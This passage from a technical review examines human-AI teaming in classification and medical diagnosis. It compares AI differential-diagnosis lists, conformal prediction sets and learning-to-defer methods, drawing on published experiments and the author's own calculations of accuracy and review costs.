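Clinicians using AMIE did better than those using search by seven points for the top ten diagnoses, but by less than one point for the first diagnosis. The top-ten figure measures how often the clinician's own list included the correct diagnosis, and part of the gain may come from longer lists, which averaged 7.6 diagnoses with AMIE and 6.9 with search. A more complete list is valuable if it leads a doctor to order the right test, but it isn't the same as a more accurate decision. On both measures, AMIE alone did better than the clinicians who used it, even though they had images and tables that it did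 not.

Clinicians used AMIE through a chat window and asked it about three questions per case, so the trial did not test a fixed list. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues came closer to testing one in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021). They gave 22 physicians in Japan 16 written cases, with two minutes for each. Half of the physicians also saw an AI's ten most likely diagnoses. Physicians could write down up to three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as correct if the right one was among them. Accuracy was 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it.

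This result depends on the lists' coverage, because Harada and colleagues selected the cases so that exactly half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. When the list contained it, 84% of answers were correct, compared with 73% in the group without lists. When it did not, 31% were correct, compared with 39% without lists. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the expected direction. If they are real and physicians would behave the same way at other levels of coverage, lists with 80% coverage would raise accuracy by seven or eight points, and lists would lower it only if coverage fell below about 40%. Interns were the most likely to be misled. In 25% of their cases with a list, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one taken from it, compared with 9% for senior physicians.

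The order of a list can matter as much as its coverage. *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* reports a trial in which 102 medical students diagnosed three rheumatic diseases, with or without a ranked list from the diagnostic app Ada. The trial found no significant benefit from the app. In the third case, the app's lists contained the right diagnosis 51% of the time but put it first only 4% of the time. Students with the app put the right diagnosis first in 20% of their answers, compared with 35% for students without the app. This difference may be due to chance, but an unranked set would not have placed the right diagnosis below wrong ones.

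### Doctors who added the AI's answer to their own

Doctors can also turn a single recommendation into a list themselves. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care doctors 12 photographs of skin conditions. The doctors could enter up to three diagnoses for each photograph, both before and after seeing one AI prediction. The prediction came with a confidence level, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The study compares kinds of explanation, and diagnosis with and without AI help, but it does not vary the number of AI predictions shown.

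Without the AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With it, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%. The AI's prediction was right in roughly 80% of cases, so doctors would have done far better than 33% by always listing it first. In about 27% of cases, they listed the right diagnosis second or third. Many doctors evidently added the AI's answer to their list but kept their own first choice. A study that counts a case as correct when any of the three diagnoses is right would not show this reluctance.

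Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. In a separate experiment, lay people's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when a plain AI label for a melanoma or a mole was wrong. This comparison exaggerates the doctors' resistance to wrong predictions, because they were right only 11.5% of the time and had few correct answers to lose. Better evidence for the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task as the doctors and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

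The study also complicates the radiologists' result on reasoning. Explanations from a language model helped the primary care doctors least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the plain prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations may have helped less because the language model was justifying another system's prediction, whereas GPT-4 gave the radiologists its reasoning for its own diagnosis.

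### Conformal sets tested without clinicians

Medical research on conformal prediction mostly tests prediction sets on stored cases, with no doctor making a decision. For example, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the method to several cancer classification tasks. When the model's top label was wrong, the conformal set contained the right one 79.7% of the time. In one breast cancer case, the set contained three subtypes that differed in their status for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The paper argues that such a set would prompt a doctor to order another test before deciding.

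Prediction sets might help doctors, but the 79.7% is the share of the model's errors for which the set contained the right label, not the share that doctors corrected. Suppose a model's top label is right for 80 of 100 patients, and the sets contain the right label for 16 of the other 20. A doctor who always accepts the top label is right 80 times. A second doctor uses the sets and finds the right label in half of those 16 cases, which adds eight correct answers. If the extra candidates also lead this doctor to reject the right label in one in ten of the 80 cases, the total is still 80. Tests on stored cases measure neither of these rates. A designer can also raise the share of errors for which the set contains the right label by making the sets longer.

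The extra candidates in a prediction set may be implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the sets of labels that several experts had given the same images. Across three conformal methods and three models, the conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. It would take a study with experts to find out whether they would quickly dismiss the unlikely classes or begin to distrust the system.

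Coverage itself may be less reliable in a clinic than in a paper. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for calibration samples of any size, clinicians may rely on samples that are too small. True coverage can then fall well below the target, as the nine-case example showed. This problem is especially likely for rare diseases because hospitals have few past cases of them.

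There is also no well-documented example of conformal sets in routine clinical use, although some tools have come close. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a prototype interface for predicting whether a lung cancer will respond to treatment. It has only two possible outcomes, so a set containing both means only that the measurements are inconclusive. Sets could be more useful in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, where a specialist must consider many candidate classes. Eye2Gene's developers compared three ways of building conformal sets and chose one that produced smaller sets on average. This choice is reasonable if specialists decide better with smaller sets, as lay people did in the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, but nobody has tested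 this with specialists.

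## Prediction sets compared with learning to defer

In most studies with doctors, someone looked at every case, whatever the AI displayed. Learning to defer saves some of this work by letting the AI answer certain cases alone, so a comparison with prediction sets has to count people's time as well as the team's errors. Experiments show that a person and an AI can do better with deferral than either would alone. But no trial seems to have randomly assigned people to deferral or prediction sets, so the evidence on which leads to more accurate decisions is indirect.

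### Training a model to pass cases on

The most accurate routing rule gives each case to the model or the human expert, whichever is more likely to be right. Training the system to minimise the team's errors directly is computationally hard because the number of errors changes in jumps, so designers minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, and much later work builds on it.

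Their model has one output for each label and an extra output that means "pass to the person". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Let q_y be the share of the true label y, and q_0 the share of the extra output. The loss for one training case is

−log(q_y) − m × log(q_0),

where m is 1 if the person answered that case correctly and 0 if they did not. When the person was wrong, the second term disappears and the model simply learns to predict the label. When the person was right, the model can lower its loss by raising either share, so the two compete. The loss depends on whether the person was right, but not on which label they chose.

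Let h be the person's chance of being right on a given kind of case. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is smallest when each label y gets a share of P(y | x)/(1 + h) and the extra output gets h/(1 + h). For the doctor who is right 70% of the time, the extra output gets 0.70/1.70, or 0.41. On the clear photograph, label 1 gets 0.90/1.70, or 0.53, so the AI answers. On the blurred one, label 1 gets 0.40/1.70, or 0.24, so the system defers. Dividing everything by 1 + h doesn't change which share is largest, so the trained system follows the optimal rule. Researchers call a loss with this property consistent.

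The original loss from Madras and colleagues lacks this property. When Mozannar and Sontag extended it to ten image classes, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the person's stayed constant, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

Consistency is less helpful when the model is too simple to represent the best classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe a task with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and a straight line can separate the labels only within the smaller one. A linear classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. In 200 similar artificial tasks, joint training made teams 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the classifier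 first did. The gain appeared only when the loss did not penalize the classifier's errors on cases that the expert got right.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) puts limits on how much joint training can matter in tasks with two labels. In the worst case, training the classifier first raises the team's error rate by at least 1/(d + 1), where d is the classifier's VC dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern it can fit. That is ten percentage points for d = 9 but only one for d = 99, so joint training may matter less for today's large models. Training in stages also lets the classifier learn from cases where nobody recorded the person's answer, which is an advantage over joint training.

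Much of the later theory refines these guarantees. Researchers found in 2023 that the 2020 loss and a 2022 alternative can fail to find an error-free combination of classifier and rejector even when the chosen type of model contains one, according to *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). That paper offers losses that avoid this problem and are also consistent. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) seeks similar guarantees for systems that choose among several experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes joint training from a two-stage approach that adds a deferral rule to a finished model. The two-stage approach suits designers who cannot retrain the model. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) treats deferral as closely related to choosing among several AI models to save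 computation.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, extend deferral from predicting labels to choosing actions, such as which interest rate to offer a borrower. This is harder because past records show only the result of the rate the lender offered. Their system can also send unfamiliar cases to people, who may adapt to such cases better than the model.

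### The price of a human decision

The accuracy of a deferral team is a weighted average. If the system passes a share d of cases to the person, team accuracy is

(1 − d) × AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps + d × person's accuracy on the cases it passes on.

Mozannar and Sontag tested two ways of training a team of a model and a person on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small photographs with recorded human answers. They simulated the person by sampling from those answers. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

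| | Images passed on | AI's accuracy on the rest | Team accuracy | Person's accuracy on images passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 48.3% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 93% |
| Separate training | 20.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 91% |

For joint training, the sum is 0.517 × 0.992 + 0.483 × 0.932 = 0.963. The simulated person was right on 95.2% of all the images but only 93.2% of the ones they received, because these tended to be hard for people too. A designer who assumed 95.2% accuracy on those images would have expected the team to reach 97.3%.

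Joint training is more accurate than separate training, but it needs more than twice as many human decisions. Suppose again that a designer values the person's time on one case as much as t correct decisions. Joint training is then worth 0.963 − 0.483t per image and separate training 0.951 − 0.205t, which are equal when t is about 0.043. Separate training is therefore the better choice if avoiding an error is worth less than the time a person spends on about 23 decisions.

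The same calculation applies to prediction sets. Let A_s be team accuracy with sets and m the share of cases on which a person decides, and let A_d and d be the corresponding figures for deferral. If sets are more accurate but need more human decisions, deferral is better overall when

t > (A_s − A_d)/(m − d).

Suppose prediction sets give 90% accuracy when a person handles every case, and deferral gives 87% when a person handles 30% of cases. Deferral is better once t exceeds 0.03/0.70, or about 0.043. Under forced choice, nobody needs to look at a set with one label. If 40% of the sets have more than one label, m falls to 0.40 and the threshold rises to 0.03/0.10, or 0.30. Automating the one-label sets removes most of deferral's advantage in this example. Under free choice, these sets can't be automated, because the person may want to override the single label.

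The formula assumes that every human decision takes equally long, but deferred cases are likely to take longer because they are often hard and the person sees no candidates. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) estimates that deferring 1% of the images to people would cut the work from 302 hours to about three for a wildlife project that collects about 109,000 camera images a month. The 302 hours assume ten seconds for every image, though the paper gives one second for an easy one. At one second for each easy image and ten for each hard one, the full job would take about 33 hours, so deferral would save about 90% of the time instead of 99%.

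A designer can also train the system with a penalty for asking the person. Mozannar and Sontag allow such a penalty for each deferral, and Charusaie and colleagues include a similar one. With a constant penalty t, the best rule defers only if the person's chance of being right, minus t, is at least as high as the AI's. For the blurred photograph, where the doctor's chance is 0.70 and the AI's is 0.40, the system should defer if t is at most 0.30.

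### What people should know about a deferred case

Most deferral research assumes that people answer a deferred case as they would answer any other. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online, who judged whether camera images from the Serengeti contained an animal. Every participant saw 80 images that an AI had deferred, 20 in each of four versions, which differed in whether they said that the AI had deferred and whether they showed its prediction. The figures in the right-hand column are approximate because they are calculated from averages in the paper.

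| | Without the AI's prediction | With the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not know what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though the study did not measure effort or time.

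Showing the AI's prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same images. When the prediction was right, many people would have given that answer anyway, so showing it raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were often unsure, and showing it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Both figures are for images without the message about deferral. If these effects stayed constant, the AI would have to be right on more than 63% of the deferred images for showing its prediction to help.

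The researchers had chosen images so that the AI was right on exactly half, which exaggerates the harm. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the test images it deferred, and at that rate the same two effects would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The researchers also warn that the pattern may not hold for other tasks or for experts. The message about deferral helped both wildlife specialists who took the test, but their results otherwise differed somewhat from the lay participants'.

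This experiment comes close to comparing deferral with a single recommendation on uncertain cases. People were about five percentage points more accurate with the deferral message alone than with the prediction alone. Because the system deferred only 1% of images, that difference amounts to about 0.05 points in overall accuracy. The choice of message would matter much more in a system that deferred a fifth of all cases.

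Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a system that labels some photographs itself and passes others to people. One neural network learned to label the photographs, and another learned to predict whether people would label them correctly. The system passed a photograph to a person when the second network was more confident than the first. The researchers used noisy photographs from ImageNet16H, with 16 possible labels, and divided 196 people into three groups. One group labelled photographs the system had passed to them and knew this, another labelled such photographs without knowing it, and the third labelled a random selection.

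People who knew about the delegation were right on 84.5% of the photographs the AI passed to them, and people who did not know were right on 83.7%. The AI would have been right on 60% of the photographs it passed on. People given random photographs were right on 67.1%. With people answering the delegated photographs and the AI answering the rest, the team was right on 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The team was significantly more accurate than either partner, so deferral achieved complementarity with real people who knew that an AI was choosing their photographs.

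Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater confidence, because people who received delegated photographs felt more capable and performed better. But the system delegated photographs it predicted people would recognise, and easier photographs could have increased both confidence and accuracy. The experiment did not vary confidence independently, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

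The message that a case had been deferred raised accuracy by 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment, while knowing about the delegation changed it by less than one point here. These results are compatible, because the second difference has a margin of error of around four points with about 65 people per group. The tasks also differed in how much extra effort could help. The deferred wildlife images were hard for people as well as for the AI, whereas the delegated photographs were mostly easy for people.

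An earlier experiment found a larger benefit from deferral, though the participants did not know they were part of a team. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had 146 people label 100 photographs with ten options each. They then calculated how each person and an AI would have done as a team if the AI had handed over to the person every photograph on which its confidence score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. The teams would have been right 87.0% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the AI alone and 71.7% for people alone. Only three of the 146 teams would have done worse than the AI alone. The rule used no information about individual people, which suggests that a simple confidence threshold can work well when a person and an AI make different mistakes.

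Another group in the same experiment could choose which photographs to delegate to the AI. They were right 74.0% of the time, less often than the AI alone. In a follow-up, Fügener and colleagues found that people were willing to delegate but judged their own knowledge poorly. Answers at the second-highest level of a four-point certainty scale were right only 68% of the time. When the system automatically delegated every photograph on which people were less than fully certain, accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points, to roughly the AI's level. Free choice from a prediction set has a similar weakness, because people have to judge when they know better than the AI.

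### An indirect comparison on the same photographs

None of these experiments included prediction sets, but two studies used the same collection of photographs at the same noise level. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a system in which people had to choose from a prediction set, and Hemmer and colleagues tested deferral.

| | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice from well-tuned sets | 76.0% | 84.8% | between about 85% and 90% |
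| Deferral | 67.1% | 75.8% | 80.0% |

The teams with sets were more accurate, but they also had more accurate people and a better AI. Compared with the AI alone, sets improved accuracy by at most about five points and deferral improved it by 4.2. These results give no good reason to expect either method to be clearly more accurate.

The difference in human effort is clearer. Deferral was about 25 points more accurate than the AI on the photographs it passed to people (84.5% against 60%) and 4.2 points more accurate overall, so it must have passed on about 17% of all photographs. With sets, people would have to decide on every photograph whose set had more than one label. Suppose people decided on all the photographs, and sets were one point more accurate than deferral with the same AI. Sets would then prevent one more error per 100 photographs but require about 83 more human decisions, so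 deferral would be the better choice if each decision were considered more than about 1.2% as bad as an error (0.01/0.83).

Researchers could make a fairer comparison without recruiting new participants. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's data include answers people gave for every photograph when shown all 16 labels, and these could be used as their answers to deferred cases. Researchers could then train a rejector for the same AI and calculate the accuracy of deferral and prediction sets on the same photographs. This comparison would not measure any effect of telling people that the AI had deferred.

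### Deferring some cases and showing sets for the rest

A system can also combine the two methods, giving people some cases without suggestions and others with a prediction set. Babbar and colleagues proposed this because sets can become very long. With one common conformal method, a fifth of the sets for CIFAR-100 photographs had more than 15 labels.

The procedure first trains a classifier with an extra output for deferral, using a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss. It then removes the calibration cases that this system would defer, rescales the remaining label scores to add up to 1, and calibrates the prediction sets on the cases that are left. The coverage guarantee therefore applies only to cases the system does not defer. The smaller calibration sample makes coverage less stable, so a system that defers 20% of cases needs about 25% more calibration data to compensate.

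Babbar and colleagues also state a theorem that the sets contain fewer wrong labels on average for the cases the model keeps. They assume that the conformal score rises with the model's probabilities, and that the model's average loss is no higher on those cases than on all cases. In the proof, they take a higher average score for the true label to imply a higher cut-off, which is not true in general.

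Suppose there are four labels and three kinds of case:

| Share of cases | Score of the true label | Scores of the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05, 0 |

With a permitted error rate of 15%, the cut-off can be 0.40, and no set contains a wrong label. If the system then defers the middle half of the cases, perhaps because people are good at them, the average score of the true label rises from 0.57 to 0.74, and the usual logarithmic loss falls. But the cases in the top row now make up 20% of the remainder, more than the permitted 15%, so the cut-off has to drop to 0.10. The sets for those cases then contain all three wrong labels, and the average number of wrong labels per set rises from 0 to 0.6. Deferral is therefore likely to shorten sets when it removes the cases that are hardest for the AI, but not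 necessarily otherwise.

In the simulations, it did shorten them. These are the results for CIFAR-100 with a simulated person who was right about 70% of the time:

| Cases deferred | Average set size, other cases | AI's accuracy, other cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| 5% | 3.22 | 68.4% | 68.0% |
| 10% | 2.81 | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| 20% | 2.36 | 73.0% | 72.3% |

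The fall from 3.75 to 2.36 is less of an improvement than it looks, for two reasons. The smaller figure leaves out the deferred cases, on which the person has to choose from all 100 labels. It also comes from a different selection of photographs, whose sets may have been fairly short even without deferral. The team accuracy in the table does not involve sets, because it counts the AI's top label as the final answer on every case the system keeps.

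After an experiment in which sets and single answers gave equal accuracy, Babbar and colleagues ran a second to see how people use prediction sets combined with deferral. They divided 60 people into two groups and showed both the same 15 CIFAR-100 photographs. One group saw an ordinary conformal set for each photograph. The other saw shorter sets for 12 of the photographs. For the other three, they saw no suggestions, only a message that the classifier was really unsure and was deferring to avoid misleading them.

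People with the combined system were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for people with ordinary sets (p = 0.002). They also found the system more useful and trusted it more. On the 12 photographs for which both groups saw sets, accuracy was 88% with the combined system and 81% with ordinary sets (p = 0.058). These 12 photographs account for about 5.6 points of the nine-point difference, and the three deferred ones account for the other 3.4, so shorter sets seem to have contributed more than deferral.

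The researchers selected the photographs in a way that favoured the combined system. For each of the 12 photographs that were not deferred, both sets contained the true label and the new set was shorter. For each of the three deferred photographs, the ordinary set left out the true label. Ordinary sets therefore missed the true label on 20% of the photographs, although their target was 10%. A real system would also defer some cases for which the set contained the true label, and so withhold a set that could have helped. With randomly chosen photographs, the advantage would probably be smaller.

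The misleading sets strongly influenced answers on the three deferred photographs. The paper measures "bias" as the share of all answers that were wrong and came from the displayed set, and this share was 93.3%. At least 93.3% of the errors therefore came from the set, and at most 6.7% of answers were right.

The sets did not cause all of those errors. Judging by the overall averages, people who saw no suggestions were right on only about 28% of the same three photographs, so most people would have been wrong anyway. The sets seem to have lowered accuracy by around 20 points. On the 12 other photographs, the bias measure shows that almost all of the errors with ordinary sets were wrong labels from the set. With the shorter sets, only about half were, so some people rejected a short set that contained the right answer.

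This experiment suggests that deferring some cases can improve a system that shows prediction sets. It had no group that worked with deferral alone, so it did not test whether adding sets improves a system that already defers.

### Asking for help when the set has several labels

Another combination uses the set to decide when to involve a person, as in the simulation by Bary and colleagues and in KnowNo, a robot planner that Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. In KnowNo, a language model proposes several possible next actions and conformal prediction reduces them to a set. If more than one action remains, the robot asks a person to choose. If the person always picks the right action when it is in the set, the system can go wrong only when the set omits it, so the coverage target is also a minimum success rate. The success rate can be lower if the person makes mistakes.

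With this method, the AI decides cases where the set has only one label, and the person must choose from the set in the rest. This saves human time, as described earlier. But like older confidence thresholds, it refers a case to the person whenever the AI is uncertain, whether or not the person is likely to know better.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests the idea on 15 datasets about problems such as fraud, loan defaults and equipment failure. Each task has two labels, and missing a case of the rarer one is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. A human reviews any case whose prediction set is empty or contains both labels. With only two labels, this amounts to deferral based on the conformal prediction set.

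In the benchmark, ordinary conformal sets contained the true label in only 30.5% of the rare cases on average, although the overall target was 90%. For failures in a truck's air-pressure system, the figure was below 1% with some models. Most of the missed cases probably received a single wrong label, which the system would act on without asking a reviewer. Using a separate cut-off for each label raised average coverage of the rare cases to 92.2%, but the system then sent 38.3% of all cases to a reviewer.

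Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a review costs. Singh and colleagues derive a break-even price, which is the reduction in the cost of the AI's errors divided by the share of cases that need review. Their main comparison gives the following average costs per case, in units of one false alarm:

| | Cases sent for review | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, adjusted for the cost of errors | 0% | 0.340 |
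| Separate cut-off for each label | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Version that asks for review more often | 71.9% | 0.021 |

These costs appear to exclude the reviews themselves, since even a cost of 0.1 per review would add 0.072 to the bottom row. By the paper's formula, review lowers the total cost if each review costs less than (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, or about 0.51, for the system with separate cut-offs, and less than about 0.44 for the version that asks more often. The latter has the lower total cost of the two only if a review costs less than about 0.36. At 0.5 per review, its total would be 0.38 per case, which is higher than for the AI alone. The paper reports a better result at that review cost, 0.313 against 0.510 for the AI alone, but these numbers do not match the figures in the table.

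The benchmark involved no human reviewers, and its main results assume that reviewers would always be right. When Singh and colleagues allowed for human error, the savings disappeared once reviewers were wrong in about 18% of cases. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people given deferred wildlife images got about 40% of their answers wrong. Reviewers could easily exceed the 18% rate if they find their deferred cases as hard.
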